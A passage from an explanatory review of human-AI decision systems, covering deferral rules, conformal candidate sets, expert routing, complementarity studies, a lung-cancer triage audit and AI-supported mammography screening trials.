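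Performance depended on how many tiles caught fire. With the best margin, players did about 30% better than people without help and 2.3% better than the AI alone. Both differences were statistically significant. The AI alone played much better than unaided people, so the players added only a small improvement. The researchers chose the best of about 40 margins using the same games in which they measured performance, which probably somewhat exaggerates the lead over the AI.

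The game also doesn't show whether restriction is better than advice. No group saw the AI's suggestions and could still choose another tile, so the experiment compares restriction only with no help and with the AI alone. The researchers call it a toy game and recommend studies of real tasks, but note that large experiments are expensive. The game experiment cost £5,280, and the photograph study cost £7,150 even though it involved no domain experts.

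## Deferring some cases and giving candidate sets for the rest

A candidate set helps only if it narrows the choice. A list of 15 diagnoses barely narrows it, and if the right diagnosis is missing, the list can lead the doctor towards a wrong one. Babbar and colleagues tested adaptive prediction sets with a standard classifier for photographs in 100 categories, and one photograph in five got more than 15 labels. They proposed deferring some cases to the expert, with no labels shown, and giving candidate sets for the rest.

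Babbar and colleagues object to the simpler fix of hiding every set above a certain length, because the person may do no better on those cases and the promised coverage no longer applies to the sets that remain. Suppose coverage is 90%, a fifth of the sets are long, and the long ones always contain the true label. Coverage among the remaining sets is then only 87.5%.

### Building sets for the cases the classifier keeps

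The combined method changes the order of the steps:

1. Train the classifier and a deferral rule together, using a record of where the person is right. Babbar and colleagues used Mozannar and Sontag's technique, with a weight on the deferral output that controls how often the system defers.
2. Apply the rule to the calibration cases and discard every case that it would defer.
3. Compute the threshold from the remaining calibration cases in the usual way.
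4. Apply the rule to each new case. If the rule defers, the person sees a deferral notice and no labels. Otherwise they see the set that the threshold produces.

The coverage guarantee then holds among the cases the classifier keeps. The deferral rule is fixed before calibration and applied to each case separately, so a new case that the classifier keeps is exchangeable with the calibration cases it kept. The guarantee doesn't apply to deferred cases. A 20% deferral rate leaves 800 of every 1,000 calibration cases, so a hospital would need 1,250 labelled cases to get the same precision as 1,000 would give without deferral.

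The guarantee can fail if the hospital uses the calibration cases to tune the deferral rule. Suppose it picks the confidence cut-off that 70% of those cases pass. Only the calibration cases influenced the cut-off, so they are no longer exchangeable with the new case. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) offers two remedies. One recomputes the cut-off for every new case with that case included. The other computes it once and adds a safety margin, which gives a guarantee that holds for most calibration samples instead of on average over all of them. The two performed almost identically on everyday photographs and retinal images, and the second needs far less computation.

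Babbar and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, with a target coverage of 90%. The table gives the average number of labels in the sets for kept photographs.

| Deferral rate | Classifier's first choice correct on kept cases | Regularised adaptive sets | Adaptive sets | Simplest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.2% | 3.75 | 4.61 | 3.26 |
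| 5% | 68.4% | 3.22 | 4.16 | 2.48 |
| 10% | 69.9% | 2.81 | 4.05 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 73.0% | 2.36 | 2.93 | 2.07 |

The average set size may have fallen from 3.75 to 2.36 labels partly because the first figure includes the hard photographs that the system later defers. If those photographs would have averaged 9.3 labels each, the others would already have averaged 2.36 without any change in the threshold. However, Babbar and colleagues also compared the two methods on the kept photographs alone, at 95% coverage, and the combined method still gave smaller sets.

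### Deferral doesn't always shorten the sets

Babbar and colleagues offer a theorem to explain these results. It says that if the classifier's average loss is lower on the kept cases than on all cases, the sets for the kept cases will contain fewer wrong labels on average. The proof is for scores that rise with the classifier's probability, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A lower loss means that the classifier gives the true label a higher probability on average.
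2. If that average is higher, the threshold probability for including a label is higher too.
3. A higher threshold lets in fewer wrong labels.

The second step doesn't follow. At 90% coverage, the threshold depends on the lowest tenth of the true-label probabilities, whereas the average depends on all of them. Deferral can raise the average while making the lowest tenth worse. In this invented example, the system defers 40 of 100 cases:

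| Probability given to the true label | All cases | Kept cases |
|---|---|---|
| .1 | 8 | 8 |
| .5 | 42 | 2 |
| .9 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | .67 | .78 |
| Threshold for 90% coverage | .5 | .1 |

Among all 100 cases, the tenth-lowest probability is .5. Among the 60 kept cases, the sixth-lowest is .1, so the software must now include every label with a probability of at least .1. Suppose there are three possible labels and the two wrong ones always split the remaining probability equally. No set contains a wrong label under the old threshold, but the 60 sets contain 20 wrong labels in total under the new one. The usual training loss, the average negative logarithm of the true label's probability, still falls from .53 to .42, so the theorem's condition holds but its conclusion is false.

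A sensible deferral rule could produce this pattern. Under learning to defer, the classifier hands over the cases where the person does better than it does, which aren't always the cases where it does badly. If doctors are good at moderately hard lesions but even worse than the classifier at unpigmented melanomas, the rule should defer the moderately hard lesions and keep the unpigmented melanomas. The kept cases then include a larger share of the classifier's worst failures.

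The second step becomes valid if we also require the rule to defer at least as large a share of the cases that the original sets miss as it defers overall. The threshold then can't fall, apart from rounding in small samples, so no kept case gets a longer set than before. In the example, the rule deferred 40% of all cases but none of the eight that the original sets missed. If it had deferred four of those eight and 36 of the .5 cases, the threshold would have stayed at .5.

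The theorem also compares the kept cases with all cases. This comparison requires that, under the old threshold, the kept cases had no more wrong labels, on average, than all cases did. The proof assumes this second condition without showing it, but it is plausible for most deferral rules. A hospital can check both conditions before it adopts a rule by counting labels and misses in its calibration cases.

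Babbar and colleagues illustrate the idea with artificial data in which the system defers the 15% of cases with the lowest true-label probabilities. That rule meets the first condition by design, but they acknowledge that it requires knowing the true labels. Xu and colleagues point out that average set size doesn't necessarily fall steadily as a system rejects more cases, particularly when the rejection rule is based on something other than the classifier's confidence. Their method therefore tries a range of cut-offs and picks the one that gives the smallest sets.

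### The combined system with real people

Babbar and colleagues then recruited 60 lay people through Prolific, in two groups of 30, to label 15 photographs from the same collection. One group saw an ordinary conformal set with every photograph. The other group saw the combined system's shorter sets with 12 photographs and a deferral notice with the remaining three. The notice said that the classifier was "really unsure" and was deferring to avoid misleading the participant with wrong suggestions.

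| | Ordinary sets | Combined system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 15 photographs | 67% | 76% |
| Accuracy, 12 kept photographs | 81% | 88% |
| Usefulness of the help (out of 10) | 6.32 | 7.93 |
| Trust in the model (out of 10) | 6.87 | 8.00 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for kept photographs (*p* = .058). The gain came from harder photographs. On the third that were easiest for the classifier, people with the combined system did no better (83% compared with 87%).

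On the three deferred photographs, the ordinary sets held only wrong labels, and 93% of the responses were errors taken from the set, so at most 7% were right. The averages in the table imply that people who saw the notice instead of a misleading set did better, but still got only roughly 28% of these photographs right.

For the kept photographs, 19% of responses with ordinary sets were wrong labels from the set, and these made up nearly all the errors. With the shorter sets, that share fell to 6%, but about another 6% of responses were wrong labels from outside the set. Removing tempting labels evidently prevented some errors, but other people still erred by ignoring a short list that contained the answer.

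Cresswell and colleagues object that the researchers hand-picked the photographs, which invalidates the coverage guarantee. For the 12 photographs that were not deferred, the ordinary set and the combined system's set both had to contain the true label, and the combined system's set had to be shorter. For the three deferred photographs, the ordinary set had to miss the true label. The ordinary sets therefore contained the true label for 12 of the 15 photographs (80%), while the combined system's sets contained it for all 12 that were not deferred. The screen described the classifier as "90% sure" in both cases.

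The comparison is still fair for photographs of these two kinds, because both groups labelled the same ones. It supports the conclusions that a set without the true label can be worse than no set, and that people probably do better with the shorter of two sets when both contain the true label. It can't measure how much the combined system would help in ordinary use, because the selection excluded both kinds of case in which that system can do harm. In one, its shorter set omits a true label that a longer set would have included, and in the other, it defers and withholds a set that would have helped.

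A system that defers must often withhold a candidate set that contains the true label. If ordinary sets miss the true label in 10% of all cases and the system defers 20%, at least half of the deferred cases would have had a set containing it. In the experiment, however, none of the deferred cases had such a set. Withheld sets could be useful even when they are long. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, sets averaging 30 labels were useful for some of the hard photographs.

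### Automating the one-label sets

In Babbar's system, the person still decides every case. Another design saves work by letting the software handle cases with one-label sets and sending the rest to a person. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of methods for analysing brain networks, proposes this for brain scans. Scans with empty sets or sets of several labels would go to a neuroradiologist.

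The meaning of an empty set depends on how the software builds the sets. The review treats an empty set as an alarm for unusual pathology or a faulty scan, but with the simplest score it may only mean that the case is ambiguous. With some randomised versions of adaptive prediction sets, it usually means that the classifier is extremely confident. The alarm can also miss unfamiliar scans, as a confidence threshold can.

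The more serious problem is that average coverage doesn't limit errors among the automated cases. In the earlier example with two possible diagnoses, every one-label set was wrong even though coverage was 90%. If the software handles one-label sets automatically and sends only the other cases to a person, nobody sees those errors.

#### An audit of patients released without review

In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in records of 123 people with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. A model trained on a different group of patients, in which deaths were more common, estimated each person's risk. The audited rule releases a patient without review if the candidate set contains only "survives", flags them for urgent attention if it contains only "dies", and defers them to ordinary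 review if it contains both or neither. Li and colleagues count flags as review because a clinician must handle them.

Because fewer of the new patients died, the researchers shifted all the predicted risks to match the death rate in a sample of 31 patients. They used another 31 for calibration and the remaining 61 to test the rule, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. These are the results for a model based on clinical data:

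| | Overall coverage | Patients sent to review | Patients who died, released without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, original risks | 91.7% | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, shifted risks | 91.0% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | – | 95.6% | 1.7% |

The rule released nearly two in five of the patients who went on to die. The first two columns don't reveal this, because they show only that coverage was on target and that the review workload fell by more than half. The release decision was still somewhat informative, since 15% of the released patients died, compared with 23% of all patients.

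This result is consistent with the coverage guarantee. With 90% coverage and a death rate of 23%, the sets can leave out the true outcome for up to 44% of the patients who die, as long as they include it for everyone else. If a condition is rarer than the miscoverage rate, the sets can leave it out for every patient who has it.

Setting a separate threshold for each class, the usual remedy for unequal class miscoverage, prevented most of these releases, but only by sending almost everyone to review. Calibration samples of 31 patients contained seven deaths on average. About three in four samples had fewer than the nine deaths that a 90% target requires, and with those samples the rule could release nobody. When Li and colleagues used samples of 61 patients, almost all the samples had enough deaths, but 85% of patients still went to review and the rule released 7% of those who died. A sample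 of that size contains only about 14 deaths, so the single worst-scored death still sets the threshold.

The exact figures are uncertain because they come from one group of patients, and the release rate among patients who died varied widely between splits (a standard deviation of about 21 points). A second model, based on features of the scans, released about 41% of the patients who died whether or not the researchers shifted its risks. So the shift doesn't always explain a high release rate, but both models had ordinary coverage despite releasing many of the patients who died.

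StratCP, the method in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, first selects patients for immediate action while capping the expected share of false calls among them, and then gives candidate sets for the rest. But in the audit, capping deaths at 15% of released patients would have permitted the release of 39% of those who died, because the released group was large. To protect patients with the condition, a hospital has to cap the share of those patients who are released.

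### Using the set to choose an expert

When several experts are available, a system can use the labels in a set to choose whom to ask. In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) let the classifier decide cases whose set has one label and send each of the others to the expert who is best at telling the labels in its set apart. They measure this by each expert's accuracy on past cases where both the true label and the expert's answer are in the current set.

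Suppose one dermatologist is right on 80% of all past lesions but on only 70% of those that were moles or melanomas. A colleague is right on 65% of all lesions, mainly because of errors on keratoses, but on 90% of the moles and melanomas. If the candidate set for a new case is "mole or melanoma", the software sends the case to the colleague. If the set contains nearly every diagnosis, the software sends it to the first dermatologist, who is more accurate overall.

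The researchers tested the method on 10,000 images of skin lesions with seven possible diagnoses. The nine experts were simulated, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. On their own, the three classifiers were right 81% to 84% of the time, and the system reached 90% to 91% by deferring about a third of the cases. The best competing method, which trains a deferral rule, had similar accuracy (89% to 90%) but needed 8,000 labelled cases from each expert, compared with 840 for the new method.

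The new method needs fewer labels but deferred more cases, 32% to 39% compared with 7% to 15% for the trained rule. Bary and colleagues attribute this difference to the trained rule's classifier, which had trained for longer and was four or five points more accurate alone. With nine experts, the new method saves about 64,000 labels at the start and then requires about 25 more human decisions for every 100 cases. The extra decisions would cancel out the saving after roughly 260,000 cases, so the method suits smaller projects and teams whose members change often.

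It also assumes that an expert is equally good at all cases of a given class, so it can't account for a particular doctor struggling with unpigmented melanomas. The estimates are also rough, because the software had only 20 past cases of each diagnosis per expert. For a set with two labels, that gives at most 40 cases, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 40 cases has a standard error of about six percentage points. Picking the highest of nine such estimates will sometimes favour an expert who was just lucky.

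Paat and Shen, in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use candidate sets to decide which experts' answers to count. Every expert first labels the case freely. The software ignores experts whose answer is outside the set, and uses the others' past mistakes to work out which label in the set their answers support most strongly. It keeps the experts whose answers fit that label. These experts then choose again, only from the set, and the majority label is the final answer.

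In simulations with five experts and everyday photographs in ten categories, this method was right 98.1% to 98.5% of the time with three different classifiers. A single expert was right 95.2% of the time, and the classifiers alone were right 92.7% to 96.3% of the time. The simulated experts' mistakes were modeled on those of real annotators but were independent of one another. Real people tend to mislabel the same blurred photographs, which makes a majority vote less useful. A real expert asked twice about one photograph would also probably repeat the first answer if the set allowed it, so the second round may add little. Because everyone labels every case, the method gains accuracy through more human work, whereas the method by Bary and colleagues asks one person about some of the cases.

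### What the reviewer should see

In the system by Bary and colleagues, the set determines who gets the case, but the experts whose answers were recorded never saw it. A hospital that builds such a system has to decide whether to show experts the set. In *Learning to Guide Human Experts via Personalized Large Language Models*, Banerjee, Teso and Passerini (2023) point out that a suggestion can anchor experts to the machine's answer, while plain deferral leaves them without help on the riskiest cases. They propose giving experts written guidance that informs the decision without suggesting one.

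Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tested "guided deferral". A language model read reports of spinal MRI scans and judged whether they described a narrowing at a particular level of the spine. The team gave the 30 most uncertain of 540 judgements to 20 biomedical researchers, none of whom specialised in spinal disorders. Participants answered first and moved on if they agreed with the model. If they disagreed, they saw its main reason for the diagnosis, its main reason against, a conclusion and a probability, and could then change their answer.

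All 20 participants became more accurate after seeing the guidance, and on average they were more accurate than the model. Whether they changed their minds also depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply going along with it. In the Serengeti experiment, by contrast, the classifier's predictions on deferred images made lay people less accurate. The results may differ because the Serengeti participants saw the prediction before deciding, whereas these participants had already chosen an answer.

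The study can't show how much of the gain came from the written reasons. On a yes-or-no question, participants could tell from the appearance of any guidance that the model disagreed with them, and a second look might have helped even without the guidance. No group was told only that the model disagreed, and no group saw the guidance before answering. The procedure also gave participants no chance to correct a mistake they shared with the model.

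In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) let software choose, for each question, between the AI's answer, a radiologist working alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They tested this on recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays by radiologists with and without AI assistance, pooling the readings because different radiologists had read different images. The AI, the unaided radiologists and the assisted ones were each right about 92% of the time. Choosing between the three raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of the questions going to radiologists.

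These radiologists had seen the AI's output, so the replay includes their reactions to it, unlike the usual replay of unaided decisions. It doesn't include their reactions to receiving only selected cases. On two larger datasets, the researchers had to simulate the assisted readings. On the real readings, a rule based only on which condition the question was about matched the best result, without using the image or the AI's confidence. Such a rule is a fixed list of the conditions for which to use the AI, a radiologist or both, and a hospital could draw one up from its own records.

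A candidate set shown on a deferred case would also lack the promised coverage, because the method by Babbar and colleagues sets its threshold using only kept cases. The hospital could calibrate a second threshold on deferred cases alone, but the sets would usually be long, since the classifier tends to do poorly on those cases. To limit anchoring, the hospital could ask for the doctor's diagnosis first, then show the set only if that diagnosis isn't in it. None of these studies tested that arrangement or compared a deferral notice alone with a notice plus a properly calibrated set.

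## Whether the team beats both the human and the classifier

Most of the experiments described so far tested whether a deferral notice or a candidate set makes people more accurate. Complementarity is harder because the team must also beat the classifier alone. The table shows both comparisons for the main experiments on deferral and candidate sets. A dash means there is no figure for the same cases.

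| Experiment | Person alone | Classifier alone | Together | Artificially balanced cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues: deferral notice, lay people | 58.4% | 50% | 61.9% | Yes, the classifier was wrong on half |
| Jabbour and colleagues: deferral notice, clinicians | 62% | about 10% | 55% | Yes, nearly all were classifier errors |
| Cresswell and colleagues: sets, lay people, objects | above 83.3% | 83.3% | above both | No |
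| The same, emotions | below 59.1% | 67.2% | 59.1% | No |
| The same, names | below the team | 91.1% | no higher than 91.1% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues: sets, lay people | 41% | 57.5% | 66% | Yes, half hard and three quarters degraded |
| Babbar and colleagues: sets and deferral, lay people | – | – | 76% | Yes, hand-picked |
| Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez: restricted choice, lay people | 76.0% | 84.8% | – (graph only) | No |

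Among the rows with enough information to judge, only the object task shows complementarity on cases that nobody had balanced, and people working alone already beat the classifier on that task. The team in Zhang's experiment also beat both the human and the classifier, but on a mix of photographs that the researchers had designed. In the fire-fighting game, which isn't a labelling task, players with restricted choices also narrowly beat the AI.

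The Serengeti result shows that a win on balanced cases may mean little. Over all the deferred images, the classifier would have been right 57.7% of the time and people about 60%, an estimate based on their accuracy when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. Because only 1% of images were deferred, this two-point lead adds about 20 correct labels per 100,000 images. Nobody measured people's accuracy on the other 99%, so we don't know whether the team beats a person working alone.

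Balancing the cases can also change how people decide. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* reports an experiment in which radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Without AI, they flagged 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. With AI, they flagged 75% and cleared 86%. Overall accuracy rose from 74% to 80%, but most of this apparent gain arose because the unusual mix of cases had lowered the radiologists' accuracy without AI. When radiologists had originally read the same mammograms in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, they were right on 80% of them.

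### The record up to 2023

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled differences below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team minus person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
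| Team minus the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the team usually did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, and the most important factor was whether the human or the AI was more accurate. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

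Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. On both, the AI was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, so people would have done better by always following the AI. On birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but people who are good at a task may also have information the AI lacks.

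The meta-analysis contains little evidence about deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, and their pooled result of +0.22 was far from statistically significant. The studies in the meta-analysis also predate current models, so they are best read as a historical baseline.

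Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and reached a more hopeful conclusion. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. With such feedback, the difference between the team and the better of the human or AI alone was +0.12, compared with −0.17 without it, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Feedback is also much easier to arrange in an online study than in a clinic.

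### The ceiling on a team's accuracy

A system that chooses, case by case, between the person's answer and the classifier's will be wrong whenever both are wrong, however well it chooses. Its accuracy can therefore exceed the classifier's by at most the share of cases that the person gets right and the classifier gets wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this share on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The questions included whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a chatbot was being deceptive. The researchers recruited 416 people through Prolific and, for each question, compared the most common answer among three raters with the answer from Anthropic's language model Sonnet.

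| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The model was right on 65.3% of the questions and people on 62.5%. Perfect routing would be right on 78.0%, which is 12.7 points better than the model, because 12.7% of the questions were ones that only people got right. In general, routing can improve on the more accurate of the two by at most the share of questions that only the less accurate one got right.

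If human and model errors had been unrelated, people would have been right on 62.5% of the questions that the model got wrong. They were right on only 36.7%, because questions that are hard for a model also tend to be hard for people. This overlap reduced the possible gain from 21.7 points to 12.7. The 12.7-point figure is higher than it would be on many ordinary tasks, because Shi and colleagues excluded datasets on which a screening model was right at least 70% of the time.

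#### Why the ceiling can be too high or too low

Some of the possible gain may be luck that no system could exploit. Suppose a classifier is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions and a person answers by tossing a coin. The coin will be right on about half of the classifier's errors, so the ceiling is 85%. But no system can tell when the coin will be right, so none could use it to beat 70%. Some of the raters' correct answers were probably guesses too, so the 12.7 points overstate what better routing could achieve.

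*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proposes using perfect routing as the benchmark for complementarity, at least where the stakes are high. By that standard, a system that only chooses between the two answers cannot achieve complementarity, because it can at best equal the benchmark. With the figures above, a team with 75% accuracy would also fail, despite beating both the person and the model by about ten points. The usual benchmark, the better of the two average accuracies, is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt a system.

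Showing a person a set of candidate labels can make the team more accurate than perfect routing would, because the set can lead the person to an answer that neither they nor the classifier would have given alone. For example, a doctor working alone might call a melanoma a keratosis, while the classifier ranks mole first and melanoma second. Perfect routing fails here because both are wrong, but a doctor shown "mole or melanoma" may recognise the melanoma.

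In Zhang's experiment, the team beat both the human and the classifier on hard degraded photographs with shorter candidate sets. The classifier's first choice was always wrong on these photographs, so perfect routing could only have matched the 23.6% accuracy of people working alone. People with candidate sets reached 45.1%, which shows that candidate sets can raise accuracy above the limit of deferral.

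### Why low confidence may not find the right cases

Most deferral systems use the classifier's low confidence to predict its errors, but this doesn't distinguish the questions that people can answer from those that nobody can.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 420 lay people from Prolific and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The questions covered general knowledge, long texts, specialist science and the detection of deceptive behaviour. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority vote of human raters 49.9%. On 8.9% of questions the people were right and the model was wrong, so a system that always sent each question to whichever would get it right would have reached about 78%.

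The researchers selected the questions on which the model was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth of each dataset. Low confidence was a good sign that the model might be wrong, as its accuracy on these questions fell to 37.7%, but individual participants were right only 28.4% of the time. Under the accounting rule for deferral, giving all of these questions to one person would have lowered the system's overall accuracy by about 1.2 points.

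Xu and colleagues also tried rules that compared the model's confidence with the person's. The best rule got 69.3% of all 952 questions right, 0.4 points more than the model alone. That difference is about four questions, and the study was far too small to establish it. On the low-confidence questions alone, the combined systems were significantly better than either people or the model in analyses of individual answers, but not in analyses of majority votes.

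On most of the datasets, people could answer few of the questions that the model got wrong, so even a high error rate left little room for human help. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model was wrong on 81% of the test questions, but people were right on only 12.5% of all of them. The errors were more complementary on two datasets about detecting deceptive or harmful behaviour, and on one of these people were slightly more accurate than the model (83.3% compared with 81.7%). But on the deception datasets, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so it could not be used to decide when to defer to a person.

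Xu and colleagues acknowledge that specialists might do much better on the scientific questions. Their study is good evidence that lay people review uncertain expert-level answers poorly, but weak evidence about specialist reviewers in a clinic.

#### Results that differ between datasets

Shi and colleagues found a larger potential gain from combining the person and the model, but no more reliable way to achieve it. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and source of human answers. For each one, they used the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which favours routing. The average result was still 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

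The average conceals large differences. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, the researchers compared several ways to estimate confidence from the model's internal workings. These are some of the results when the system chose whichever answer had the higher estimated confidence:

| Dataset | Model alone | People alone | Routing with a simple probe | Routing with a trained confidence estimator |
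|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional intelligence in conversations | 41.0% | 46.1% | 48.3% | 41.0% |
| Unsafe agent plans | 76.9% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Bias and fairness | 48.3% | 37.9% | 46.6% | 39.7% |

On the first two datasets, at least one confidence measure identified enough cases where people did better for the team to beat both the human and the classifier alone. On the bias questions, neither measure did, and the trained estimator sent too many questions to people. The best measure varied across datasets. Most of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, particularly for bias, where there were only 58 questions.

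Rules based on a question's content didn't solve the problem. The researchers listed the kinds of question on which people had done better in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, and asked a language model to send similar questions to people. Average accuracy across the eight datasets was about one point lower than with the model alone, though the difference wasn't significant. Knowing where people have an advantage in one set of tasks may therefore not help with another.

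#### Help that makes people repeat the model's mistakes

Both studies also gave people short, fixed-length lists of candidate answers with explanations. Xu and colleagues showed the model's two most likely answers on low-confidence questions, which raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had right and by 5.3 points on those it had wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

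Shi and colleagues showed people three answers in random order, without the model's confidence. People's overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without the list and 61.7% with it), but their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7.3 points on the questions it got right. The share of questions that only people got right therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. This lowered the routing ceiling, the accuracy possible if each question went to whichever of the two would get it right, from 78.0% to about 72.4%.

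Sometimes the top candidate was wrong but the right answer was elsewhere on the list. On a dataset about lying, people who chose from such a list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. However, the comparison between people with and without lists wasn't a controlled experiment. The model that wrote the lists also lacked the web search that the benchmark model had used on two datasets, and accuracy on one of those datasets fell by 26.3 points. Poor suggestions probably account for part of the lost accuracy.

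### When the person's knowledge can improve the decision

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who doesn't know how good the AI is. In the basic model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown number. If the person knew exactly how the AI's estimates relate to the truth, any extra information in them would help. If the person knows only that the AI's estimates track the truth to some minimum degree, they are still guaranteed to help when the AI's errors and the person's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions.

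When the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee requires

**covariance of the errors < AI's covariance with the truth × share of the person's variance that is error**

where covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together. The left side is the highest value the person considers possible, and the AI's covariance with the truth is the lowest. If that covariance is at least 0.4 and error makes up half of the variance in the person's estimates, the covariance of the errors must be below 0.2. The more the errors overlap, the better the AI has to be or the worse the person has to be before using the AI is certain to help. Byun and Wilder describe this as a move from complementarity towards automation.

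In a comparison on forecasting and social-science questions, people and language models made positively correlated errors. Asking the models to consider factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't consistently remove it. The theory compares the team only with the person, so even a guaranteed gain over the person wouldn't mean that the team beats the AI. It also concerns people who don't know how the AI performs. A hospital that records its doctors' and classifier's errors on the same cases could relax the theory's condition.

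*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a related model that includes how much people trust the AI and whether they recognise that its evidence overlaps with their own. Depending on the AI's capability and the amount of overlap, the outcome can be complementarity, automation or a team that the AI has made worse.

Even accurate knowledge that the classifier lacks may be useless for a particular decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved that consulting a person has value only if something they might say would change the best action. In the earlier example with three options, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the chance of melanoma is above 13.8%. If the classifier's estimate is 40% and the doctor's knowledge lowers it to 20%, the estimate is better but a biopsy is still the best action. If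 the classifier's estimate is 5% and the doctor's knowledge raises it to 20%, the best action changes from a review to a biopsy. At 20%, a review has an expected loss of 6.8 and a biopsy 5, so the doctor's knowledge reduces the expected loss by 1.8. The value of asking the doctor is the average reduction over all the opinions they might give.

Shah and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays that five board-certified radiologists had read for five conditions. They estimated how much each radiologist's readings improved the classifier's probabilities and how much they improved the decisions. When a false alarm and a miss were equally bad, radiologists who improved the probabilities more also tended to improve the decisions more (an average correlation of +0.48). When a false alarm was five times as bad as a miss, the classifier's probabilities were rarely close to the threshold where the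 decision would change. In that setting, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value for the decision in 97% of the cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most.

Deferring the X-rays where a radiologist is most likely to change the decision may work better than deferring the most uncertain ones. With equal penalties for misses and false alarms, and enough time to review 10% of the X-rays, this rule gained 0.088 units per case. Choosing the cases closest to the decision threshold gained 0.074, and choosing those where the radiologist would add the most information gained 0.046. When misses were five times as bad as false alarms, the first two rules did about equally well. The calculations treated the majority opinion of the other four radiologists as the truth. They also relied on past readings, so they don't show how radiologists would respond to a deferral notice.

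### Mammography in practice

Breast cancer screening has the largest tests of AI that affects how much human attention a case receives. In Sweden, Germany and the UK, two people normally read each mammogram. AI could save work by clearing easy cases, and it doesn't miss the same cancers as human readers.

*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each of 249,402 Danish screenings. When the AI was set to match the radiologists' specificity (the share of healthy women cleared), it flagged 1,156 of the cancers found by screening, and the radiologists flagged 1,252. But the AI flagged 117 of the cancers that appeared between screenings, compared with 39 for the radiologists. Perfect routing would therefore have found at least 78 more of the 2,033 cancers than the radiologists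 did. This pattern is partly due to the definitions, because a cancer counts as found by screening only if radiologists recalled the woman.

#### The Swedish trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see every score and, when it was 8 or higher, marks on suspicious areas.

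| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant, but the difference in cancers between screenings was not. The trial still met its main goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse on cancers between screenings. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44.2%.

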